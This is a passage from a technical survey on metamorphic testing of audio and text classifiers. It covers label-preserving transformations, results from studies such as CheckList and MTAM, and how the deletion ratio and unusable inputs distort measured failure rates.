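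Salamon and Bello stretched their recordings by factors from 0.81 to 1.23 and shifted the pitch by up to 3.5 semitones in either direction, ranges they chose so that the labels would stay valid. Training on the pitch-shifted copies did not lower accuracy for any of the ten classes. Wrongly labelled copies probably would have lowered it, so this result gives some indirect support for the pitch range.

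Large changes in speed make speech hard to follow, and even a small change can alter the correct class if the class depends on timing. For example, a program that sorts heartbeats into fast and slow should change its answer when the recording speeds up.

### Filters

A low-pass filter weakens frequencies above a chosen cutoff. A very simple one replaces each sample with the average of itself and the previous sample, which is a one-dimensional blur. At 16,000 samples per second, the values 0.4, −0.4, 0.4, −0.4 form a tone of 8,000 Hz. Their averages are all 0, so the tone disappears. A slower rise of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 becomes 0.15, 0.25, 0.35 and keeps its shape. A high-pass filter weakens frequencies below the cutoff.

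Traditional telephone lines carried only about 300 to 3,400 Hz, and callers understood each other, although "s" and "f" were easy to confuse. A low-pass filter at 3,400 Hz is therefore a fair test for most spoken words, while one at 500 Hz leaves speech muffled and hard to understand. The 3,400 Hz filter can also completely remove the song of a high-pitched bird. A high-pass filter at 300 Hz barely affects speech but removes much of the rumble of an idling engine.

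### Trimming and gaps

Trimming removes samples from the beginning or end of a recording, which loses nothing if they contain only silence. Software usually detects silence by looking for stretches below a loudness threshold. If the threshold is too high, trimming also removes quiet consonants, which can turn "stop" into "top". In a long recording of a short event, such as a gunshot, a cut in the wrong place removes the event, so the label no longer matches the recording.

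Shifting a recording in time carries the same risk, because samples moved past the start or end are lost. The keyword study shifted its training recordings by up to 100 milliseconds, which is safe for a word with a pause on both sides but can cut off part of a word that fills the whole one-second recording.

### How often mild changes alter the answer

Bedmutha and colleagues measured how several mild changes to recordings affected SenseVoiceSmall, a speech model that also labels other sounds. They used 200 five-second clips of breathing, coughing, crying, laughter and sneezing. The model labelled 63.5 per cent of the original clips correctly.

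| Change | Predictions changed (%) | Wrong answers corrected | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch down 2 semitones | 28.5 | 14 | 31 |
| Pitch up 2 semitones | 30.0 | 18 | 29 |
| Slowed to 0.9 times the speed | 25.5 | 10 | 30 |
| Sped up to 1.1 times the speed | 28.0 | 14 | 29 |
| Volume down 6 dB | 5.5 | 2 | 7 |
| Volume up 6 dB | 1.5 | 3 | 0 |
| Middle tenth of the clip silenced | 15.0 | 4 | 22 |
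| Middle tenth of the frequencies removed | 2.5 | 3 | 0 |

The number of violations depends heavily on the scoring rule. Raising the pitch changed 60 answers, all of which count as violations if the tester compares predictions. Only 29 of these changes replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. Another 18 changed a wrong answer to the correct one, and the other 13 replaced one wrong answer with another.

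The researchers assume that every change preserves the event. This is plausible for a shift of two semitones, since a cough at a slightly higher pitch is still a cough. It is less certain for the silenced clips, because half a second of silence can cover most of a sneeze. Some of the 22 lost answers may therefore be false alarms.

As with glass blur on images, stronger transformations did not always change more predictions. The share of changed predictions rose from 21.0 to 28.0 per cent when the speed went from 1.05 to 1.10, then fell back to 21.0 per cent at 1.15.

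These rates are for one fairly weak model. Qwen2-Audio, a larger model, labelled 91.5 per cent of the same original clips correctly. The study was meant to improve accuracy by taking a vote among a model's labels for several versions of a clip, and this raised SenseVoiceSmall's accuracy to 73.0 per cent.

### One pitch shift, several tasks

Shifting the pitch of a spoken word by a few semitones leaves the word intact, so a keyword classifier should give the same answer. This expectation is weaker for a speaker classifier, because people recognise voices partly by pitch. Raising a 120 Hz voice by nine semitones brings it to about 200 Hz, which may make a man sound like a woman. The same problem arises for an instrument classifier, because a cello shifted up an octave moves into the range of a violin.

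Emotion recognition is the best-studied case. In *Best Practices for Noise-Based Augmentation to Improve the Performance of Emotion Recognition*, Jaiswal and Mower Provost (2021) altered each of 900 recordings of actors in ten ways. For each of the 9,000 pairs, three listeners judged by majority whether the altered version conveyed the same emotion as the original, in terms of activation (how calm or excited the speaker sounds) and valence (how negative or positive).

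Background noise rarely changed the perceived emotion, even when it was loud. Changes to the voice itself often did:

| Change | Altered perception on one dimension (%) | On the other (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch raised | 22 | 7 |
| Pitch lowered | 29 | 10 |
| Speech sped up | 13 | 3 |
| Speech slowed down | 28 | 6 |

The 2021 paper reports the larger figures for activation, but *Implicit Design Choices and Their Impact on Emotion Recognition Model Development* (2023), a thesis that describes the same experiment, reports them for valence. The paper also describes the size of the pitch change inconsistently, once as three half octaves and elsewhere as factors of 1.25 and 0.75. Either way, a tester who lowers the pitch and expects the same emotion will be wrong for more than a quarter of the recordings.

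The noise results are better evidence of faults. The researchers tested a neural network that sorts recordings into low, medium and high activation, and it scored 67 per cent on the original recordings. When they added sounds such as rain or wind at 20 dB, the score fell by 33 points, to about the level of guessing. People heard the same emotion through such noise, so most of the added errors are faults in the network.

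### DeepCruiser's catalogue for speech

Du, Xie and colleagues (2018), in *DeepCruiser*, built a tool of that name for testing speech recognisers, which turn speech into text. The metamorphic relation is that an altered recording should produce the same text. DeepCruiser counts a test as failed when the share of wrong words or characters exceeds a threshold. Its transformations fall into four groups:

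| Group | Transformations |
|---|---|
| Volume | volume change, low-pass filter, high-pass filter |
| Speed | speed change, pitch shift |
| Clearness | white noise, harmonic extraction |
| Unaffected | dynamic range compression, trimming of silence at the start and end |

The paper describes all of these except harmonic extraction. In common audio software, this operation keeps steady tones and removes short bursts, which can weaken consonants such as "t" and "k". "Unaffected" means that compression and trimming leave volume, speed and clarity largely unchanged. The term suits speech recognition, but compression alters differences in loudness that other classifiers may need.

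Du and colleagues warn that an extreme transformation can make audio unrecognisable to people, for example because the volume is too low or the frequency too high. They limited the strength of each transformation and changed volume, speed and clarity at most once each. They checked by hand that their 100 source recordings were clear, since a quiet or noisy source is more likely to cause a false alarm. But they did not report how many of the altered recordings people could understand.

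*ASTER* (2023) presents a tool that tests speech recognisers for people who stutter, and about 31.43 per cent of the failures it reported were false positives. Some of its recordings were malformed, and people could not make out the words. A person therefore makes the final decision on each reported failure. One of the three research questions in *Generative Testing of Automated Speech Recognition Systems* (2026) is whether people find the generated recordings natural and intelligible.

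### Acoustic scenes and keywords

An acoustic scene classifier identifies the setting of a recording, such as a park or a railway station. Moreira, Furtado and Nogueira (2020), in *Testing acoustic scene classifiers using Metamorphic Relations*, tested six learning algorithms. They first reordered the training examples and the attributes that describe each recording, which should not affect the result. The only violation came from a random forest, an algorithm that combines many decision trees, whose accuracy fell by 2.34 per cent in one test. Random forests make random choices during training, so a difference of this size does not necessarily mean the code has a bug.

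Three proposed relations alter the sound. The zero-crossing rate, which measures how often the wave changes sign, was the most robust to all three. A volume change can't affect it, because multiplying every sample by the same positive number never changes a sample's sign. Adding traffic noise would be a fair test of keyword recognition, but a scene classifier has to recognise the background, so the same noise can turn a recording of a quiet park into one of a street.

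Testers of keyword classifiers can use the noise and small time shifts that developers add in training, as well as changes that the classifier has not trained on. Some source recordings are unclear even before they are altered. In *Going In Style* (2022), 30 listeners correctly identified 95 per cent of unaltered Speech Commands recordings. A tester who discards every altered recording that people misidentify would therefore discard about 5 per cent even if the transformation changed nothing.

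### MTAM and audio moderation

Content moderation software checks uploads for abuse, pornography or malicious advertising. *Metamorphic Testing for Audio Content Moderation Software* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents MTAM, a tool for testing such software on audio. Its metamorphic relation is that the software should still classify a harmful clip as harmful after a change that preserves the clip's meaning.

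The researchers collected 2,000 altered clips from YouTube, WeChat, Bilibili and TikTok to find realistic changes. Twenty annotators judged whether each clip was harmful, whether someone had altered it on purpose to get past moderation, and how. The check left 1,603 clips (80 per cent). The other 20 per cent were unsuitable as examples. This figure is not a deletion ratio, because MTAM did not produce the clips.

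From the pilot study and earlier research, the team derived 14 relations in three groups:

- five basic changes to the signal, which affect its timing, position in space, frequency or loudness, or insert extra sound
- seven compound changes, which combine basic ones into effects such as echo, reverberation and dynamic range compression
- two changes to the way the words are spoken, in pronunciation or fluency

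The researchers tested one academic model and five commercial products: Gladia and AssemblyAI for English, and Baidu, Tencent and NextData for Chinese. The products appear to convert speech to text and then classify the text, so an error can arise in either step. The researchers altered harmful clips that the software had flagged in their original form. The error finding rate is the share of altered clips that the software wrongly passed as harmless.

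| Software | Average error finding rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Tencent | 51.1 |
| Gladia | 38.6 |
| Baidu | 35.1 |
| AssemblyAI | 18.3 |
| NextData | 16.7 |

These averages are approximate. The paper's detailed results for Gladia, for instance, average about 35 per cent. For the academic model, the paper gives a highest rate of 45.7 per cent in its summary but 49.3 per cent in its results. Rates for individual transformations ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. The rate for dynamic range compression did not exceed 9.3 per cent on any system.

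To check whether people could still understand the altered clips, the researchers had three annotators rate a random sample of 2,000 of the 22,071 clips on a scale from 1 to 5. The annotators heard each clip without its original, so they could not use the original to guess the words. The average score was 4.91 for harmfulness and 4.29 for recognisability, and the annotators agreed closely (a kappa of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement).

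The high score for harmfulness is good evidence that most clips kept their class. If every rating were either 1 or 5, an average of 4.91 would mean that only about 2 per cent were 1s. The evidence for recognisability is weaker, because with an average of 4.29, up to 18 per cent of ratings could be 1s, although the ratings could also be a mixture of 4s and 5s. The paper gives only averages over all transformations, which are not enough to calculate a deletion ratio. If the least recognisable clips came mainly from the transformations with the highest error rates, the proportion of errors that were false alarms would be higher than the proportion of all clips that were unusable.

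Wang and colleagues also retrained an openly available voice-safety model on some of the altered clips. Before retraining, its error rates on the harmful test clips ranged from 20 to 100 per cent, depending on the transformation and the type of content. Afterwards, nearly all were at or below 15 per cent, and the highest was 40 per cent. This suggests that most of the altered clips still contained enough information to identify their class, although a network may learn to use traces that people can't hear.

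## Transformations of text

A tester can brighten a photograph by one step out of 255, or add inaudibly faint noise to a recording. Text does not allow such small changes because it consists of separate characters, with no intermediate values between "a" and "b". The smallest possible edit adds, removes or replaces one character, and even that can reverse the meaning, as when "The app is now working" becomes "The app is not working".

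The usual measure of an edit's size is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into another. It is a poor measure of how much the meaning changes. The two sentences about the app are at distance 1 and contradict each other, while "I loved this film" and "What a wonderful movie" are far apart and mean nearly the same. A tester therefore can't keep texts usable just by limiting this distance.

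Most current text classifiers first split a text into tokens, which are common words or fragments of words. A misspelling can break a familiar word into several rare fragments, so an error that a reader barely notices can greatly change the network's input. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) describes a library of 68 text edits and gives changes in the tokens as the common reason they affect language models.

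### Character edits

Software usually makes a character edit as follows.

1. List the words that contain letters, often leaving out names and very short words.
2. Choose some of them at random. The severity level sets how many.
3. Pick a random position in each chosen word.
4. Remove the letter there, swap it with the next one, insert a letter, or replace it with a letter from a neighbouring key.

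| Edit | Usually harmless | Changes the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | friend → frend | friend → fiend |
| Swap | friend → freind | trial → trail |
| Insertion | friend → friend​d | laughter → slaughter |
| Neighbouring key | friend → frienf | loved → lived |

Two of the six ways to remove one letter from "friend" produce other real words, "fiend" and "fried". These are worse for a tester than obvious misspellings, because a reader who sees "frend" corrects it automatically but has no reason to correct "fiend". A tester can guard against this by looking up each edited word in a word list and removing a different letter if the word is listed.

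*Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) gives an exact procedure for adding keyboard typos. The software lists the tokens that contain a letter and draws the number of edits from a binomial distribution with one trial per listed token. It then picks that many tokens at random and, in each one, either doubles a letter or replaces it with a neighbour on the keyboard, so "a" can become "q", "w", "s", "z", "x" or "aa".

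If each of 20 eligible tokens has a 0.1 probability of receiving a typo, a text gets two typos on average, but the chance that it gets none is 0.9^20, or about 12 per cent. A stable classifier automatically passes these unchanged texts, so a tester should exclude them before computing a violation rate.

Heavy misspelling makes words unreadable. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) gives the example of a question about the capital of Chile in which the software misspelled "capital" as "apitpul". *Beyond Clean Accuracy* (2026) applies typos at rates of 5, 10, 20 and 40 per cent to film reviews and sentence pairs, and keeps the original labels at every rate.

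A text can withstand more damage if it repeats its main clues. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) reports that typos at a rate of 20 per cent changed 28 per cent of a 0.8-billion-parameter model's answers on HANS, a set of sentence pairs for which the model must determine whether one sentence follows from the other. The same rate changed at most 3 per cent of its answers when it sorted patient descriptions by urgency. The patient descriptions contain several clues to the right answer, so some survive the typos. In a short sentence pair, one damaged word can remove the only clue, and a changed answer may then be a false alarm.

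A few character edits are invisible to readers. Tran's library can replace a Latin "a" with the identical-looking Cyrillic letter, or insert zero-width spaces inside a word. These edits cannot make the text unreadable, but they test resistance to deliberate tricks more than to ordinary typing errors.

### Word edits

The choice of word matters as much as the choice of edit. Many tools pick words at random but skip stop words (very common words such as "the", "of" and "was"). Attack tools look for the word with the most influence on the classifier. TextFooler removes each word in turn, measures how far the classifier's confidence falls, and edits first the word whose removal lowered it most. In "The food was cold but wonderful", that word is probably "wonderful". Because the correct class depends on the same word, editing it is also most likely to make the text unusable.

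**Synonyms from a dictionary.** The most common source is WordNet, a database that groups English words by sense.

1. Choose a word that is neither a stop word nor a name.
2. Look up its synonyms in WordNet.
3. Pick one at random and put it in the sentence.

The weak point of synonym replacement is the lookup, which can return a synonym for the wrong sense of a word. "Hot" can describe temperature or taste, so "The room was hot" may become "The room was spicy". Tran's library avoids some of these errors by first using the rest of the sentence to determine which sense the writer meant.

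**Synonyms from word vectors.** A word vector is a list of numbers that a program computes from the contexts in which a word appears.

1. Choose a word and fetch its vector **a**.
2. Compare it with the vector **b** of every other word by cosine similarity, **a**·**b** / (|**a**||**b**|), which is 1 when the two point in the same direction.
3. Replace the word with one of its nearest neighbours.

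Words with opposite meanings often appear in the same contexts. Both "good" and "bad" fit in "The service was ___", so their vectors can be close together, and the software may replace one with the other.

**Synonyms from a language model.** Some language models, such as RoBERTa, can fill a gap in a sentence.

1. Choose a word and replace it with a blank.
2. Have the model list the words most likely to fill the blank.
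3. Pick one of them.

The words a language model suggests fit the sentence but may not preserve its meaning. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, gave RoBERTa the sentence "I really ___ the flight", and its suggestions included "enjoyed", "loved" and "regret". *Beyond Accuracy* proposes keeping only words that both the model and WordNet supply. For "The room was hot", this would exclude "spicy", which WordNet may offer, and "cold", which the model may offer.

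Even a correct synonym can alter the expected output. Cho and colleagues point out that replacing "great" with "superb" may raise a sentiment score. A tester who expects an identical score will then get a false alarm, though the change doesn't matter if the classifier returns only "positive" or "negative".

**Deletion** removes a word from the text. *Augmentex*, a tool for corrupting text, can remove any word at random. This can reverse a sentence's meaning, as when "The food was not good" becomes "The food was good". Removing only stop words may be no safer, since many standard lists include "not". Tran's version keeps negations, question words and logical words. *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models* (2026) mainly removes words from a list of 508 fillers such as "also" and "actually".

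**Insertion** adds a blank between two words and has a language model fill it. The *Reliability Scaling Laws* study uses RoBERTa for this. In "The food was ___ good", "very", "really" and "not" all sound natural, but "not" reverses the meaning, so a tester should exclude negations from the model's suggestions.

Swapping two neighbouring words can leave a request clear, but it can also change who did what to whom, as when "This is the dog that bit Ben" becomes "This is the dog that Ben bit". *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested 41 models on recognising what a user wants from a digital assistant. Random swaps of neighbouring words lowered accuracy by only 2.2 percentage points on average. Typos lowered it more for most of the competitive models, by between 6.9 and 26 points, although Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lost only 1.3.

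### Sentence edits

Contraction needs only a table of phrases and their short forms. The software finds phrases such as "do not" and "it is" in the text and replaces one or all of them with "don't" or "it's". This almost never changes the meaning. Removing the apostrophe as well is riskier, since "we're" becomes "were".

The software edits punctuation by listing the marks in the text and removing or replacing some or all of them. Readers can usually still understand the text, but the change sometimes alters its meaning. For example, replacing the question mark in "This is your best work?" with a full stop turns an insult into praise.

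Paraphrasing rewrites the whole sentence, so the software does not choose a word.

1. Give a language model the text with an instruction to reword it and return nothing else.
2. Discard the reply if it is empty or identical to the source.
3. Give the reply to the classifier.

Rewording text with a model produces more natural sentences than word-by-word replacement, but gives the tester less control over what changes. For example, a model might reword "I can't say how much I loved it", which is praise, as "I can't say I loved it much", which is not. When the classifier is itself a language model with written instructions, the tester should change only the text, as Cho and colleagues do. Otherwise, a changed answer could come from the new instructions.

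Back-translation is an older way to paraphrase. The software translates the text into another language, the pivot, then back into English, and discards the result if nothing has changed. Tran notes that a more distant pivot language causes more drift. The loss of meaning can be systematic. Finnish uses the same pronoun for "he" and "she", so translating "She fired him" into Finnish and back can produce "He fired her". A topic classifier should return the same class for both sentences, but a program that determines who fired whom should return different answers.

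### The same edit in two tasks

Suppose one classifier sorts reviews by topic and another by sentiment. For the review "The phone's camera is not good", the correct topic is "technology" and the sentiment is "negative".

| Edited text | Topic | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| The phone's camera isn't good | technology | negative |
| The phone's camera is good | technology | positive |
| The phone's camera is not bad | technology | positive |
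| The restaurant's soup is not good | food | negative |

Removing "not" is a fair test of the topic classifier, but in the sentiment test, a classifier that correctly switches to "positive" would appear to fail. Replacing the phone with soup changes the topic but not the sentiment. A share of unusable texts measured on one task may therefore be wrong for another.

### Invariance and expected change

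An edit that changes the correct class can still make a good test if the tester knows the direction of the change. Ribeiro and colleagues call this a directional expectation test in CheckList, the testing method and tool they introduced in 2020. CheckList also has invariance tests, which make an edit that should preserve the class and check that the prediction stays the same. Its third type of test uses small sets of labelled examples and doesn't compare outputs.

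In one directional test, the researchers added a phrase such as "You are lame." to tweets about airlines. If s is the classifier's sentiment score, with higher values for more positive text, the test requires

s(x′) ≤ s(x) + 0.1.

If a tweet scores 0.40 before the addition, a new score of 0.35 or 0.45 passes and 0.55 fails. The original words stay intact, so the edit is less likely to produce nonsense than replacing words in the middle of a sentence. The test is one-sided, though, so a classifier that ignored the added phrase would pass.

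Ribeiro and colleagues tested three commercial products in late 2019, along with BERT and RoBERTa, two openly available language models that they had trained on film reviews.

| Edit | Expected result | Microsoft (%) | Google (%) | Amazon (%) | BERT (%) | RoBERTa (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap two neighbouring letters | same class | 5.6 | 10.2 | 10.4 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| Replace neutral words | same class | 9.4 | 16.2 | 12.4 | 10.2 | 10.2 |
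| Add a positive phrase | score does not fall by more than 0.1 | 12.6 | 12.4 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 10.2 |
| Add a negative phrase | score does not rise by more than 0.1 | 0.8 | 34.6 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 13.2 |

The figures are failure rates. Google's 34.6 per cent is strong evidence of a fault, because adding "You are lame." would rarely, if ever, make a complaint more positive. The rates for neutral words are less certain, because the replacements came from RoBERTa and some may not have been neutral in context. In a separate trial, people who used CheckList found almost three times as many bugs as those without it.

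Sekhon, Ji and colleagues (2022), in *White-box Testing of NLP models with Mask Neuron Coverage*, later ran CheckList's edits on their own copies of the two open networks:

| Edit | BERT failures (%) | RoBERTa failures (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One typo | 6.6 | 3.0 |
| Two typos | 11.6 | 5.2 |
| Punctuation | 5.4 | 4.8 |
| Contractions | 2.9 | 1.0 |

A second typo nearly doubled the failure rate. Changing contractions produced the lowest failure rates but probably the fewest false alarms, because the edited text means the same as the original.

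### A taxonomy of language relations

*Systematicity, Compositionality and Transitivity of Deep NLP Models* (Manino, Rozanova and colleagues, 2022) sorts existing metamorphic relations by the transformation, which can act on characters, words or sentences, and by the property that the outputs must satisfy.

| Property | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | the same class has the highest score before and after | a typo should not change the topic |
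| Similarity | s(y, y′) > θ | a reworded question should get a similar answer |
| Order | s(y) < s(y′) | an added positive sentence should raise the sentiment score |

Here y and y′ are the outputs for the source input and the transformed input. In the similarity row, s measures how alike two outputs are, and the tester chooses the threshold θ. In the order row, s is the score of a single output. CheckList's invariance tests require equivalence, and its directional tests mostly require a looser form of order.

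Nearly all the relations in the literature started from one source text. Manino and colleagues defined relations over two or three. In one experiment, they added the same sentence to two film reviews. If the classifier scored review A as more positive than review B before the addition, it should still do so afterwards. The tester does not need to know how positive the added sentence is. Pairing reviews also yields far more tests, because k reviews form about k² ordered pairs. The experiment's 10,605 reviews gave more than 112 million.

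A version of RoBERTa violated the relation in 4.5 per cent of cases when the addition was "Here is my review:" and in 10.0 per cent when it was "My friends were happy, though." Some violations may be trivial, because a tiny shift is enough to reverse the order of two reviews that start with almost equal scores. A tester may want to require a minimum gap. The classifier had misjudged the reviews that appeared in the most violations from the start.

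Cho and colleagues have since collected 191 metamorphic relations from 44 papers. The most common requirement is that the outputs be equivalent, and the second most common is that they differ. The team tested three language models, including GPT-4, with 36 of the relations. On average, 18 per cent of the tests violated the relation, but a manual check found that many of these violations were false alarms.

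False alarms are hard to avoid in text because the transformations are loosely defined. The identity sin(x) = sin(π − x) specifies the new input exactly, but "replace a word with a synonym" is only a guideline. Two programs that follow it can produce different sentences, one usable and one not. Failure rates from two studies of "synonym replacement" are therefore comparable only if both used the same algorithm.

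### The sentiment study of November 2026

Karanam and Bhargav (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing for Evaluating Robustness of Sentiment Analysis Models*, tested DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, after training on SST-2, a collection of film reviews with positive and negative labels. They applied four edits to about 200 short reviews. The paper reports the share of tests that passed, from which the violation rates follow:

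| Edit | Method | Expected result | Violations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym | fixed list of replacements | same class | 0.0 |
| Typo | change to a character | same class | 1.5 |
| Word order | simple reordering rules | same class | 3.5 |
| Negation | template that inserts "not" | opposite class | 71.5 |

With 200 reviews, these rates correspond to 0, 3, 7 and 143 violations, so typos and word order differ by only four reviews. The perfect result for synonyms is also weak evidence, because a review that contains no word from the fixed list stays unchanged and passes automatically, and the paper doesn't report how many reviews this applies to.

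Karanam and Bhargav conclude that the model handles negation poorly, but their printed examples suggest that much of the problem may lie in the edits. One edited review begins "it 's a not bad thing when a movie has", and another reads "not the heavy-handed film is almost laughable as a consequence". The second is not an English sentence, and a reader would probably still take it as negative. A classifier that still labelled it negative would therefore be right, but the test would count that as a failure.

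The paper lists both examples as violations, but in each one the model changed its answer from negative to positive, as the relation requires.

BERT did much better on well-formed sentences. Ribeiro and colleagues built sentences such as "The food is not poor" from templates, and counted either "positive" or "neutral" as correct. BERT failed 13.2 per cent of these tests, but 84.8 per cent of those with more complicated negations, such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't". BERT does have trouble with negation, but 71.5 per cent is not a reliable measure of how much.

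The word-order edits have a similar problem. The paper's example, which changes "I really liked this movie" to "This movie I really liked", is natural English. But the printed violations start with "seems it like" and "script the kicks in", which look like swaps of the first two words.

The paper shows four violations of the relations that require the class to stay the same, two from typos and two from changes in word order. In three of them, the model switched from positive to negative on a review that reads as critical, including one that complains of a film's "foot-dragging rhythms". In these three cases the edit seems to have corrected a wrong answer, so a tester who compared the new answers with the labels would count them as passes.

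### Ready-made corrupted texts

Image testers have had ImageNet-C since 2019. Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, found no equivalent for the film reviews of the IMDB website and built one. They imitate four errors that people and their devices make when typing or translating. *Corrupted-Text*, the accompanying software library, first collects the most common words in a dataset, then edits words at random:

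| Error | How the software picks the replacement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong autocorrection | a common word at a small Levenshtein distance | great → treat |
| Wrong autocompletion | a common word with the same first three letters | terrific → terrible |
| Wrong translation | a WordNet synonym, regardless of context | hot → spicy |
| Typo | one letter replaced with a random letter | film → fiqm |

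Each word receives at most one error. If the software finds no word with the same first three letters, it tries a wrong autocorrection instead. The severity ranges from just above 0 to 1 and is roughly the share of words the software edits. A simple classifier's accuracy on the IMDB reviews fell from 87 per cent without errors to 81 per cent at severity 0.1, 75 per cent at 0.5 and 64 per cent at 1. Guessing would give about 50 per cent.

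The lower figures are hard to interpret, because at severity 1 the software tries to damage every word. The library's page does not report how many of these reviews people could still classify. A single error can also reverse the sentiment of a short review without any visible sign of an error, as in the change from "terrific" to "terrible".

*When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used the same four errors to build AGNews-C, from news articles in four categories, and DBPedia-C, from encyclopedia entries in 14. Both datasets are classified by topic, so a wrong "terrible" does less harm than in a film review. The study concerns test prioritisation, which ranks unlabelled inputs so that people label the likely mistakes first. Its main score is higher when misclassified inputs come earlier in the ranking. An article too garbled for anyone to classify will often count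 as misclassified, so a method can score well partly by finding unusable texts.

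## The deletion ratio and what it does to test results

A tester who discards unusable inputs should record how many there were. The deletion ratio is

D = inputs discarded / inputs produced.

If a tester blurs 200 photographs and discards 12, the deletion ratio D is 12/200, or 6 per cent. Researchers seldom use this term and usually report the complement, 1 − D, as the share of valid inputs. Riccio and Tonella do so, and according to the survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), many studies give the number or proportion of inputs that people judged valid.

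Each transformation needs a separate figure for each severity level. Suppose blur at levels 1 to 5 makes 0, 0, 1, 4 and 25 per cent of the photographs unusable. The average is 6 per cent, which is too high for the first four levels and far too low for the fifth.

Moradi and Samwald (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, give counts that show how widely D can vary. Three annotators checked edited texts until they had 200 usable ones for each dataset and number of edits. To get 200 usable questions with one word removed, they had to check 221, so they discarded 21, or 9.5 per cent. The same calculation gives the other deletion ratios, in per cent:

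| Edit | Questions, 1 edit | Questions, up to 4 | Film reviews, 1 edit | Film reviews, up to 4 | News, 1 edit | News, up to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a word | 9.5 | 54.0 | 16.0 | 55.8 | 23.4 | 57.3 |
| Replace with a synonym | 16.3 | 35.1 | 9.5 | 31.0 | 6.1 | 20.3 |
| Add or remove a negation | 14.9 | 25.4 | 31.3 | 38.5 | 4.3 | 11.5 |

The classifiers had to sort the questions by the kind of answer they ask for, rate the reviews, and find the names of people, places and organisations in the news. Removing a word did the most harm in the news task. Negation did little harm there, probably because "did not visit Paris" contains the same name as "visited Paris".

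A high ratio also makes testing slower. To get n usable inputs, a tester has to produce and check n / (1 − D). Moradi and Samwald needed about a minute per text, so 200 usable questions with up to four words removed would take one person about seven hours.

### Grounds for discarding

When a text's class had changed and Moradi and Samwald's annotators could tell what the new class was, they corrected the label and kept the text. A tester who does not relabel has to discard these texts as well. In a separate study with 20 participants, which also included changes in word order, 49 per cent of the texts had become meaningless and another 12 per cent needed a new label. The deletion ratio D is therefore 49 per cent for a tester who relabels and 61 per cent for one who doesn't.

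Riccio and Tonella count validity and label preservation separately. The house number that changed from a 5 to a 1 counts as valid but not as label-preserving. A deletion ratio calculated from such a study has to combine the two counts.

Doubtful cases can matter as much. *CNS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of computer-generated images with effects such as snow, had annotators label each image "class", "partly class" or "not class". "Partly class" meant that the image showed some features of the object but not all the important ones. If annotators label 170 of 200 images "class", 18 "partly class" and 12 "not class", D is 6 per cent when the tester keeps the "partly class" images and 15 per cent when the tester discards them.

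Some software discards inputs before anyone counts them. *reWordBench* (2025) tests models that score chatbot answers. After back-translation or word deletion, its software tries again if the cosine similarity between the new text and the original is below 0.7. If people then checked only the texts that passed, they might find few unusable ones even if most attempts had failed. Computing D for the transformation itself would require a log of the rejected attempts.

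### Judges and their disagreements

People sometimes reject inputs that nobody has changed. For *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad* (2021), three crowd workers at a time decided whether sentences were comprehensible, and the majority rejected 7.83 per cent of the unaltered ones. A tester can measure this baseline by mixing original inputs in with the transformed ones. If judges reject a share b of the originals, and would reject usable transformed inputs equally often, the share that the transformation really spoiled is

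(D − b) / (1 − b).

With D = 12 per cent and b = 7.83 per cent, this is 4.5 per cent, so the transformation did not cause most of the deletions.

Moradi and Samwald's participants saw the original text next to the edited one, which makes a garbled word easier to work out. Judges who see only the edited text will probably reject more edits.

When several people judge each input, testers need a rule for disagreements. Suppose three people judge 200 recordings. Of these, 160 get no rejections, 20 get one, 12 get two and 8 get three. The deletion ratio D is 20 per cent if one rejection is enough to delete a recording, 10 per cent if the majority decides, and 4 per cent if all three must agree.

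People often disagree about difficult images. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) used 1,008 generated images designed to make pairs of classifiers disagree. Individual participants agreed with the majority of the others 85.0 to 86.8 per cent of the time, so a single judge would have differed from the majority on about one image in seven. The four classifiers matched individuals only about half the time, roughly chance level. Unclear images therefore did not cause most of the mismatch between classifiers and people.

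### How unusable inputs distort the failure rate

D covers the inputs that the tester removed. Test results also depend on the unusable inputs that remain because the check missed them or because nobody checked. Let d be their share of the inputs in the test. The classifier fails on a share q of them and on a share p of the usable inputs. With N inputs in total, there are

- N · d · q violations from unusable inputs, which are false alarms
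- N · (1 − d) · p violations from usable inputs, which are real failures.

The false-alarm share of all violations is therefore

dq / (dq + (1 − d)p).

Suppose 8 per cent of 1,000 inputs are unusable (d), and violations occur on 5 per cent of usable inputs (p) and 70 per cent of unusable ones (q). The 80 unusable inputs then cause 56 violations and the 920 usable ones cause 46. Of these 102 violations, 55 per cent are false alarms, and the apparent failure rate is 10.2 per cent, about twice the true rate of 5 per cent.

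A small share of unusable inputs can distort test results this much because q is usually far higher than p. If a picture is unrecognisable, the classifier's answer may be unrelated to the source's class. With k equally common classes, such answers are wrong in 1 − 1/k of cases, which is 90 per cent for ten classes and 50 per cent for two.

The problem gets worse as classifiers improve. With d and q as before, only the true failure rate changes in this table:

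| True failure rate p (%) | Real failures | False alarms | Apparent failure rate (%) | False-alarm share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 184 | 56 | 24.0 | 23 |
| 5 | 46 | 56 | 10.2 | 55 |
| 1 | 9 | 56 | 6.5 | 86 |

A developer who cuts the true failure rate from 5 to 1 per cent sees the measured rate fall only from 10.2 to 6.5 per cent, and will spend most of the remaining effort on images that reveal no fault in the classifier. When p is 5 per cent, d has to stay below 0.8 per cent to keep false alarms below a tenth of the violations.

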